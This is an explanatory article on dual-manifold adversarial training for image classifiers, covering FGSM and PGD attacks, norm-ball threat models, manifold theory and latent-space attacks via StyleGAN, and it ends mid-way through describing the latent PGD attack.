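# Dual-manifold adversarial training: defending image classifiers against Lp-bounded and non-Lp attacks

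## Adversarial examples, norm balls and adversarial training

Dual-manifold adversarial training (DMAT) trains image classifiers to withstand deliberate alterations of their input. It extends adversarial training, a defence that repeatedly attacks the classifier during training and trains it on the correct label of each attacked image. Ordinary adversarial training alters an image's pixels within a small limit. DMAT does this and also alters images using a generative model, a neural network that produces pictures from lists of numbers.

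An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a label, such as "robin" or "truck", from a fixed list. The image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, $\theta$, to reduce a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how wrong the output is for an image whose true label is $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

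An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it, without changing its true label. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, shows a photograph that a standard network labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. After a change of at most 4/255 to each pixel value, which people cannot see, the network mislabels the photograph. The weakness is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists work from 2004 on fooling spam filters in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It credits Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering in 2013 that an attacker can construct such inputs from a model's gradients.

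Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect of such small changes to the number of inputs. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises each value by $\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where the weight is negative shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

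### Threat models, norms and accuracy

A threat model is the set of alterations that an attacker may make, and an attack is one procedure for searching that set. A classifier may withstand a weak attack but fail against a stronger one from the same threat model, so accuracy under any single attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

Most research defines the threat model with a norm, a measure of the size of the change. Write the change as $\delta$, with one entry $\delta_i$ for each pixel value:

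- the L∞ norm is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$;
- the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$;
- the L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.

If the three pixels of an image change by $(-4, +4, +2)$ brightness levels, the change has an L∞ norm of 4, an L2 norm of 6 and an L1 norm of 10. A norm ball is the set of all changes whose norm is at most $\epsilon$. For three pixels, the L∞ ball is a cube, the L2 ball is a round ball and the L1 ball is an octahedron.

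The norm bound approximates the requirement that the picture still shows the same thing, which is harder to define. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the L∞ ball as a natural way to capture visual similarity and described fuller notions of similarity as an important direction for later work. The approximation also fails if the ball is too large. They point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier could then recover the label.

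Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy means little unless the threat model and the attack are also stated. Many comparisons use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as a widely accepted strong test.

### FGSM and PGD

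Within a norm ball the attacker looks for the change that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

In general, nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so attacks approximate the solution. The two standard attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and how fast the loss rises. Both therefore need white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the classifier and its parameters. This is a strong assumption about a real attacker, but according to NIST, researchers make it to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

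The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$\delta = \epsilon\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

It keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. If the loss is linear, this gives the best perturbation under an L∞ limit, because each pixel can be changed by the full allowed amount, regardless of changes to the others.

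A toy classifier with invented numbers shows the procedure. It sees three pixels, on the 0–255 scale, and computes the score

$$s = 0.3\,x_1 - 0.2\,x_2 - 0.1\,x_3 + 32.8 ,$$

answering "robin" if $s$ is positive and "not a robin" otherwise. The image $(100, 180, 253)$ is a robin, and its score is 1.5, which the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns into a probability of 82% and hence a loss of 0.20. The bound is 4/255, or four brightness levels.

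1. The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are the reverse of the signs of the weights: minus, plus, plus.
2. FGSM moves each pixel four levels in that direction, to $(96, 184, 257)$.
3. No pixel can be brighter than 255. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, attacks clip such values back into the valid range, which gives $(96, 184, 255)$.
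4. The new score is −0.7. The probability of "robin" drops to 33%, the loss rises to 1.10, and the answer is wrong.

FGSM finds the worst case for this linear score, but real networks are nonlinear, and a single long step can overshoot. Suppose the second pixel enters the score as $0.05\,(x_2-182)^2$, with a new constant that keeps the starting score at 1.5. The slope at 180 is the same as before, so FGSM again moves the pixel to 184. But the score is lowest at 182 and rises after that. FGSM ends at a score of 0.1, and the classifier still labels the image "robin".

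Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this by taking short steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack. With step size $\alpha$, the update for the L∞ norm is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the norm ball to the nearest point inside it. For the L∞ norm, this means reducing any pixel change larger than $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The method is called "descent" by convention, since it increases the loss by descending on the loss's negative. PGD runs as follows on the bent score, with steps of one level.

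| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 180 | 253 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 99 | 181 | 254 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 98 | 182 | 255 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 97 | 182 | 255 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 96 | 182 | 255 | −0.10 |

The second pixel stops at 182, where its slope is zero, and the third stops at the top of the brightness scale. A fifth step would take the first pixel to 95, five levels from where it began, and the projection would return it to 96. PGD found an adversarial example that FGSM missed in the same norm ball. PGD-K means PGD with K steps.

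PGD usually begins at a random point in the ball, since different starting points can lead to different peaks of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The peaks were far apart, but their loss values were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but conceded that there might be isolated, much higher peaks that such methods do not find.

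### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network with equal weight on the losses for clean images and FGSM examples, which reduced its error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In two control runs that trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error rate under FGSM was still 86.2% and 90.4%. Random noise seldom shifts an image in the harmful direction, so most noisy examples are too easy to teach the network much.

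Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the norm ball, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled images, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The inner problem is the attack and the outer problem is the training. Each iteration takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each one against the current parameters, and then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions with their original labels. Each update changes the classifier slightly, so PGD has to start over for the next batch. This makes training slow, since seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to each update.

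If the inner maximum were small for every image, no change within the ball could fool the classifier. Training doesn't prove that it is small, because PGD only approximates the maximum. The quality of the approximation matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large bounds, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained with PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

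Their early results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, show that adversarial training improves robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. They trained with seven attack steps of 2/255 each and a bound of 8/255. The classifier reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20, whereas the same wide architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training.

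NIST still regards adversarial training as one of three resilient classes of defence, although *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to larger models, loses its effect under other threat models and lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compares 186 adversarially trained models, none newer than 2024. The best robust accuracy among them under AutoAttack is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ bound of 8/255, and 62.12% on the much larger ImageNet dataset at 4/255. The corresponding clean accuracies are 93.6% and 78.80%.

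### The image manifold and the generator

All of this treats an image as a list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly and independently, but photographs are far more constrained. Setting 150,528 values at random gives static, and practically never a bird. Photographs of birds differ from one another in far fewer ways, such as the pose, the light, the plumage and the background. Researchers therefore often assume that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional set, called the image manifold, within the space of all possible images. Similarly, the surface of the Earth sits in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude are enough to specify any point on it.

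Nobody can write down the coordinates of the image manifold by hand, so a generator has to learn them. A generator $G$ is a neural network that turns a vector $z$, the latent code, into an image $G(z)$. After training on many photographs, it maps random codes to plausible new images. A small change to the code tends to change the image coherently, whereas changing pixels separately would add speckle. The set of images that $G$ can produce approximates the image manifold. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the generator, and a given photograph may have no code that reproduces it exactly.

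In mathematics, a manifold must look like flat space of a fixed dimension near each of its points. The set of images that a neural network can output may not meet this definition, for instance because it crosses itself. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), who introduced DMAT in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, state in a footnote that they use "manifold" to mean that natural images have a lower-dimensional representation, and that this may not meet the mathematical conditions.

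Wei-An Lin, Chun Pong Lau, Alexander Levine, Rama Chellappa and Soheil Feizi, all then at the University of Maryland, College Park, developed DMAT and presented it at NeurIPS 2020. The method keeps the min-max objective above and adds a second inner maximisation, in which the attacker changes the latent code within a small bound and the generator produces an image from the changed code. The classifier then trains on the sum of the two worst-case losses. Lin and colleagues reasoned that latent codes hold compressed, semantic features of an image, so training against changes to them might make a classifier rely less on fragile pixel patterns and help it resist attacks not seen in training. The generator is needed only during training, so at test time images go straight to the classifier.

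## Why training within a norm ball leaves other attacks open

Ordinary adversarial training trains the classifier only on images that PGD finds inside the norm ball around each training image. An altered image outside all of these balls does not contribute to the training loss. The classifier may still label it correctly, because networks generalise beyond their training inputs, but the training objective does not require this.

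For example, suppose someone lowers every pixel value in a photograph of a bird by 20 levels out of 255. A viewer sees the same bird in slightly dimmer light. The change has an L∞ norm of 20/255, five times the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255, so PGD never produces the darkened photograph during training.

A classifier that resists every attack inside the norm ball can still fail when the whole image is darkened, and the reverse is also possible. Two linear classifiers on three pixels show this. The toy robin classifier above has weights of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, which add up to zero, so darkening every pixel by 20 levels leaves its score at 1.5. FGSM can still fool it with changes of four levels. A second classifier has three weights of 0.1 and the same starting score. Changes of up to four levels per pixel can lower its score by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so no attack in the ball succeeds. Darkening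 every pixel by 20 levels lowers the score by 20 × 0.3 = 6, to −4.5, so the classifier gets the image wrong.

Training on one norm also leaves gaps under another, because neither norm ball contains the other at the bounds commonly used for CIFAR-10, which are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. Changing four of an image's 3,072 values by 63/255 each gives an L2 norm of 0.49, which is within the L2 bound, but each change is nearly eight times the L∞ bound. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the L∞ bound but gives an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 bound.

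### Accuracy under other threat models

How much these gaps matter depends on how well robustness carries over in practice. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one on L∞ changes and the other on L2 changes, and tested both with 12 attacks. The table gives some of the results. Spatial warping moves pixels slightly, and recolouring shifts the image's colours. The last row counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all 12 attacks on it.

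| Test | Accuracy after L∞ training | Accuracy after L2 training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.53% | 91.08% |
| L∞, up to 8/255 | 50.98% | 29.38% |
| L2, up to 0.5 | 59.36% | 70.02% |
| Recolouring | 56.27% | 33.69% |
| Pixelation | 20.57% | 14.99% |
| Spatial warping | 6.34% | 0.79% |
| Worst of all 12 attacks | 1.31% | 0.10% |

Some robustness carries over to other attacks. The L∞-trained network did better under the L2 attack than under the attack it trained on, probably because the two sets of changes overlap. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 2.3/255, well inside the L∞ ball. But both networks failed on almost every warped image. Moving an edge by a fraction of a pixel can change the values beside it by far more than 8/255.

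The rows are not equally hard tests, because there is no common scale for the strength of a warp and of a colour shift. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinarily trained network, so high accuracy under an attack may have little to do with adversarial training. Low accuracy is easier to interpret, because it shows that an attack succeeds against networks trained for robustness.

Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned an L2-trained network on warped images alone. Its accuracy under warping rose from 2.08% to 54.5%, but it lost some of its earlier robustness, with accuracy falling from 69.7% to 45.45% under L2 attack and from 28.41% to 6.09% under L∞ attack.

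They derived a bound that helps explain this. The classifier's logits are the raw class scores before it converts them into probabilities. For two threat models, let $R_1(x)$ and $R_2(x)$ be the greatest L2 distance by which an allowed change to the image $x$ can move its logits. If $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the average worst-case losses under these threat models, with $\mathcal{L}_1$ the larger, then with high probability

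$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\le D+\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R_1(x_i)+R_2(x_i)\big) .$$

Here $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images $n$ grows. If the first threat model is a set of warps and the second is the norm ball, ordinary adversarial training never computes $R_1$, so $R_1$ can stay large no matter how well the training works inside the ball.

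Training within a norm ball can still indirectly improve robustness to other attacks. When Dai and colleagues added a penalty on how far L∞ perturbations moved the logits, accuracy under warping rose from 6.34% to 19.50%, although the training data still included no warped images. Clean accuracy fell by about two points, to 83.18%, and accuracy under the worst of the 12 attacks reached only 5.52%.

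Larger changes to the less important parts of an image can also defeat norm-bounded training. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) designed an attack that changes the background much more than the main object, because viewers focus less on the background. One version allows changes of up to 4/255 in the foreground and 20/255 in the background. They trained a network on ten ImageNet classes against L2 changes of up to 2.0. Its accuracy fell below 10% when the attack kept that limit in the foreground but allowed 20.0 in the background. The test set had only 100 images, so the figure is rough. They checked that the altered backgrounds stayed inconspicuous by using a model that predicts where people look.

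A classifier that resists adversarial changes also does not necessarily group images as people would, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states. The paper examines four ImageNet classifiers (two convolutional networks and two transformers) trained on L∞ changes of up to 4/255, along with 17 other robust models.

### Where pixel-space training has its effect

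The limits of the norm ball explain why some attacks can still work after training, but not why natural-looking changes so often do. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation based on a simplified problem with exact solutions. When the size of pixel changes is limited, an attacker gains most from patterns that barely occur in real images, so training on those attacks mostly teaches the classifier to ignore such patterns.

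Their problem has two classes of images, each following a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The classes have opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the pixel values vary together. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions in image space along which the data vary independently, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along its direction. For photographs, high-variance directions tend to be broad patterns of light and dark, including overall brightness, and low-variance directions tend to be fine speckle.

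The classifier estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and labels an image by the sign of $\mu^T\Sigma^{-1}x$. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the image is under the fitted distribution. A distance of $v$ from the class mean along one direction adds $v^2/(2\lambda)$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ is the variance in that direction. The same distance therefore adds more to the loss in directions with less variance.

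Instead of a hard limit on the perturbation, the calculation subtracts a penalty of $L/2$ times its squared length. A larger $L$ makes changes more expensive and corresponds to a smaller norm ball. Along each direction the attacker chooses the step $\Delta$ that maximises

$$\frac{(v+\Delta)^2}{2\lambda}-\frac{L}{2}\Delta^2 ,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta=\frac{v}{L\lambda-1}\quad\text{if } L\lambda>1 .$$

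Suppose $L = 10$ and the image lies one standard deviation from the mean, so that $v=\sqrt\lambda$. The best step is about 0.03 in a direction with variance $\lambda = 10$ and about 0.45, or 14 times as long, in a direction with $\lambda = 0.2$. If the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, the variance is zero in every direction off the manifold, and the attack can raise the loss of an ordinarily trained classifier without limit.

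Adversarial training responds by fitting a wider distribution, which makes the attacked images less improbable. Xiao and colleagues proved that the estimated mean stays the same and that pixel-space training multiplies the variance of each direction by

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda}} .$$

For attacks on the latent code they used a linear generator, probabilistic principal component analysis, which builds an image by adding up the main directions of variation. When the data lie exactly on the manifold, this generator stretches each latent coordinate by $\sqrt\lambda$. A latent step of a given length thus produces a large image change along a high-variance direction and a small one along a low-variance direction. The stretching cancels $\lambda$ from the formula, and training on latent attacks multiplies the variance of every on-manifold direction by the same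 amount:

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{L}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L}} .$$

With $L = 10$ the factors are as follows.

| Variance of the direction, λ | Factor under pixel-space training | Factor under latent training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 13.70 | 1.19 |

The latent column is only illustrative, because pixel and latent changes have different scales and the same $L$ does not mean an equally strong attack. The contrast within the pixel column does not depend on comparing the two columns. The classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, so pixel-space training divides the weight of the rarest pattern by 13.7 but lowers that of the broadest by only 2%. If the classifier relies too heavily on a broad pattern such as overall brightness, training within the norm ball does little to correct it.

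These results rest on strong assumptions. Xiao and colleagues assumed Gaussian data, a linear generator, and enough data to learn the true mean and covariance. They also modified the min-max problem because they could not solve the original exactly. The modified version limits the average perturbation over the dataset, whereas ordinary PGD limits the perturbation of each image.

The theorem identifies the directions that each kind of training affects, but it doesn't show that latent training makes the classifier more accurate under attack. Multiplying every on-manifold variance by 1.19 scales the classifier's score without changing its sign, so latent training in this model lowers the classifier's confidence but doesn't change its label for any image on the manifold.

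Xiao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks trained on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They attacked the networks and measured the variance of the resulting images. For networks trained on pixel attacks, the attacked images had more variance than the originals along the lowest-variance directions. For networks trained on latent attacks, the increase came along the highest-variance directions. These findings agree with the theory but only weakly support its pixel-space result, because adding independent random noise to every pixel would also raise the smallest variances.

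### The dimpled-manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, reached a similar view of adversarial training through geometry. Their model describes the decision boundary, the surface in image space where a classifier switches from one label to another. In a simplified version, the image manifold is a flat horizontal sheet inside a cube, with clusters of red and blue training images on it. When Shamir and colleagues trained a small network on data like this, the boundary settled almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that took it below the red clusters and above the blue ones, although vertical walls between the clusters could also have separated them.

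In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it bends around the training images to put each one on the correct side. Because the boundary stays so close to the manifold, an attacker can cross it with a tiny step perpendicular to the manifold. This step takes the image off the manifold, and the change looks like noise because it has almost no component in the direction of real images of the other class.

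In this picture, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. Suppose each attack moves an image $2\epsilon$ off the sheet, $\epsilon$ to reach the boundary and another $\epsilon$ to get well past it. To label the attacked image correctly, the network must push the boundary about $2\epsilon$ further away. This gives an attacker moving off the sheet further to go, but Shamir and colleagues argued that the distance to the boundary along the sheet changes little. An attack that stays on the manifold would therefore remain about as easy as before.

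To test the geometry on real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They then restricted PGD to directions along the approximate manifold. On two CIFAR-10 classes, this on-manifold attack had to move an image an average L2 distance of 1.87 to change its label, compared with about 0.30 for unrestricted PGD and 0.305 for an attack restricted to off-manifold directions. The on-manifold distance was 6.2 times the unrestricted distance on CIFAR-10, 5.7 times on ImageNet and 3.6 times on MNIST.

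Much of this difference comes from the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder had a 128-dimensional code, while the images have 3,072 dimensions. If the classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction, its component along the manifold would be only about 1/4.9 of its length, so an on-manifold attack would have to travel about 4.9 times as far. The same calculation gives 6.5 for ImageNet and 7 for MNIST, both higher than the measured ratios. The experiments confirm that on-manifold adversarial examples are further away, but only the CIFAR-10 result suggests that the network became especially sensitive to off-manifold changes.

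The autoencoder was also a rough approximation. Shamir and colleagues put the average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction at 7.88, far more than the distance to an adversarial example. Their real-image experiments used ordinarily trained classifiers, and they illustrated the deepening of the dimples only on the small synthetic dataset. The claim that adversarial training leaves on-manifold distances nearly unchanged is therefore inferred from their model and was not tested on real images.

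### Attacks along high-variance directions

Xiao and colleagues tested on-manifold attacks that stay inside an ordinary L2 ball. For each class, they calculated the eigenvectors of the training images' covariance matrix and allowed PGD to change an image only along a chosen group of them. They treated the highest-variance directions as an approximation of the manifold and the lowest-variance directions as off-manifold. This method uses no generator, so poor reconstruction cannot affect the result.

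On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, an attack along the 500 highest-variance directions reduced accuracy to 12%, an attack along the 500 lowest-variance directions reduced it to 22%, and PGD in all 3,072 directions reduced it to 5.27%. The high-variance directions did more damage than the low-variance ones, the opposite of what the Gaussian model implies for an ordinarily trained classifier. This also seems to conflict with the finding that off-manifold attacks need smaller changes. Part of the explanation may be that Xiao and colleagues compared equal numbers of directions, whereas Shamir and colleagues compared 128 on-manifold dimensions with 2,944 others. The two approximations of the manifold also differ, because eigenvectors describe a whole class and the autoencoder describes the region around a single image.

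The most important result here is for an adversarially trained network. Xiao and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works well against off-manifold attacks and less well against on-manifold ones, but their published figures, as worded, contradict this. For attacks limited to 1,000 directions, their text gives an accuracy of 58.74% under the bottom (off-manifold) directions and 66.43% under the top (on-manifold) ones, which would mean the off-manifold attack did more damage. The labels are probably swapped, since the same sentence first lists the groups in the order top, then bottom.

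Swapping them would not fix every problem. The text gives the same network's accuracy as 73.22% under PGD in the full L2 ball. An attack restricted to some of the directions in that ball should not lower accuracy more than the strongest attack in the whole ball, yet both figures are below 73.22%. A larger bound or a better search in the restricted attacks could explain this. The clean accuracies also look swapped. They are 92.14% for the ordinarily trained network and 95.71% for the adversarially trained one, but adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy. These numbers are too doubtful to establish that adversarial training neglects on-manifold directions inside its own ball.

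Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on the restricted attacks. On CIFAR-10, training against changes along the top directions gave less robustness to full L2 attacks than ordinary adversarial training did. The coverage argument predicts this result, because the restricted changes are a subset of the L2 ball. A network trained only on them gets no training on the rest of the ball, and it gains no protection outside the ball either.

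On-manifold training adds protection only if its perturbations reach images that pixel-space PGD cannot. Latent perturbations can do this because their limit applies to the latent code, and a small change to the code may alter many pixels by more than the norm bound. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Xiao and colleagues attacked an L∞-trained network. Its accuracy was 50.18% under pixel-space PGD and 8.51% under PGD on the latent code, although the generator's blurry images may account for part of the drop.

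## How an attack in latent space is made

An attack in latent space changes the code from which a generator makes an image, instead of changing the image's pixels. Lin and colleagues made theirs in four steps:

1. They trained a generator, StyleGAN, on photographs from ten broad classes of ImageNet.
2. For each photograph, they searched for the latent code whose generated image looked most like it.
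3. They changed this code in small steps that raised the classifier's loss, moving no coordinate by more than 0.02.
4. They generated an image from the changed code and gave it to the classifier.

### StyleGAN and its latent spaces

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which means that its generator trains against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generated images gradually grow more like the photographs as a result.

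*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced StyleGAN, whose generator has two parts. An eight-layer mapping network turns a random vector $z$ of 512 numbers into a second vector $w$ of the same length, called the style code. A synthesis network then builds the image, starting from a 4×4 grid and doubling the resolution until it reaches full size, with two layers at each resolution. Every layer of the synthesis network receives the style code, whereas earlier generators took in the latent code only at their first layer.

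The style code acts through adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN). Each layer outputs many channels, which are grids of numbers that record where a feature occurs in the image. As *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains, AdaIN first gives each channel $h$ a mean of zero and a variance of one, then applies a scale $y_s$ and a bias $y_b$ that depend on the style:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(h)=y_s\,\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}+y_b .$$

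For example, a channel with the values (1, 3, 1, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it normalizes to (−1, 1, −1, 1). A scale of 0.5 and a bias of 3 then give (2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5). The feature occurs in the same places, but its contrast and overall level have changed.

An attacker can therefore change the image through $z$ or $w$, whose sets of possible values are called $Z$ and $W$. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) found that neither space works well for reproducing a given photograph, because a single vector of 512 numbers has to control every layer. They proposed a larger space, $W^+$, in which each layer has its own 512-number vector. Their StyleGAN had 18 such layers and produced 1024-by-1024-pixel images.

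Lin and colleagues used images of 256 by 256 pixels. Generating an image of that size takes 14 layers, two at each of seven resolutions, so a code in $W^+$ has 14 × 512 = 7,168 coordinates. The image has 196,608 pixel values, about 27 times as many. A code in $W$ would have only 512 coordinates, or one for every 384 pixel values.

Lin and colleagues placed the codes in $W$ in the first version of the paper and in $W^+$ in the published version. The accuracy figures that appear in both versions are the same, so they probably corrected the description without changing the experiments.

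### Finding the code for a photograph

StyleGAN turns codes into images but has no network for the reverse direction. To find a code $w$ for a photograph $x$, Lin and colleagues solved

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\ \mathrm{LPIPS}(g(w),x)+\|g(w)-x\|_1 ,$$

where $g$ is the synthesis network. The second term is the L1 norm of the pixel differences. The first is the learned perceptual image patch similarity, a distance that Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, designed to match human judgements.

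Pixel distances often don't match how similar images look to people. If a patch of grass shifts sideways by one pixel, most of its values change, but it still looks like the same grass. A blurred version can be closer to the original in pixel values and look much worse. Zhang and colleagues asked people which of two image patches was closer to a third, and found that the internal features of neural networks predicted the answers much better than earlier measures did.

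*AEROBLADE* (2024) describes the calculation for VGG16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs:

1. Run both images through the network and record the outputs of five layers.
2. Multiply each channel by a learned weight.
3. Compute the L2 difference between the two images' weighted outputs at each position.
4. Average the differences over all positions in a layer, then add up the averages of the five layers.

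The search for the code uses gradient descent. It starts from some code, then repeatedly generates an image, measures the image's distance from the photograph and adjusts the code to reduce that distance. Abdal and colleagues used a similar loss and found that pixel distance alone did not give good reconstructions.

Their results also depended on the starting point. For faces, starting from the average code gave a final loss about 12% lower than starting from a random one, but for cars the random start did better by about 9%. So the search finds a good code, but not necessarily the best one. Even their successful face reconstructions were slightly smoothed and lacked minor details.

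### On-Manifold ImageNet

Imperfect reconstruction makes latent attacks hard to interpret. If a classifier trained on photographs mislabels an attacked image, the cause may be the change to the code or the detail lost in reconstruction. Earlier work on training with latent attacks used digits, clothing and small faces, which have little texture. Lin and colleagues wanted to study varied natural images, so they replaced the photographs with reconstructions. In the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet (OM-ImageNet), the attacked and unattacked images come from the same generator.

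Dual-manifold adversarial training uses images from Mixed-10, an existing selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into ten superclasses. It does not use all of ImageNet because even large GANs trained on the full dataset produced images less varied than the originals. Mixed-10 has 77,237 training images and 3,000 test images. To get a larger test set, the researchers selected 69,480 images for training and 7,200 for testing by hand, with equal numbers in each class.

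StyleGAN trained on 25 million images, counting repeats, or about 320 passes through the Mixed-10 training set. Each entry in OM-ImageNet contains a latent code, the image generated from it, the original photograph and the label.

StyleGAN was probably trained on many of the test photographs. Mixed-10's own test set has 3,000 images, so at least 4,200 of the paper's 7,200 test images must come from Mixed-10's training set. According to the supplement by Lin and colleagues, StyleGAN was trained on that whole training set, although the main paper describes it as a model of the 69,480 selected training images. If the supplement is right, StyleGAN may reconstruct the test images it was trained on better than it would new photographs.

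Lin and colleagues describe the manifold information in OM-ImageNet as exact because every image lies on the set that the generator can produce and has a known code that reproduces it without error. This is true by construction, since the images were made by projecting photographs onto that set. The original photographs need not lie on it, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that projection loses some fine detail.

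NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Lin and colleagues questioned this use of "exact". One objected that realistic output does not show that StyleGAN models the underlying photographs accurately, and asked them to measure the mismatch. Another wrote that the paper did not discuss whether the search for a code has a unique solution. Exactness in the narrow sense does not require a unique solution, since any code the search returns reproduces its own generated image perfectly.

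$W^+$ also contains many codes that the mapping network would never produce. The paper first defines the approximate manifold as the images that come from random vectors $z$, but for OM-ImageNet it uses the much larger set of images that the synthesis network can make from $W^+$. Abdal and colleagues fitted cats, dogs, paintings and cars into the $W^+$ space of a StyleGAN trained only on human faces. When they blended the codes of two such images, outlines of faces appeared. They suggested that the early layers still produce a face and the later layers cover it. An image can therefore be on the manifold under the second definition without resembling anything in the generator's training data.

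### PGD on the latent code

The attack, called OM-PGD-K, applies PGD to the code instead of the pixels. It begins with a random change $\lambda$ to the code, with each coordinate between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, and then repeats the update

$$\lambda^{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_\eta\Big[\lambda^t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\lambda\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(g(w+\lambda^t)),y)\big)\Big].$$

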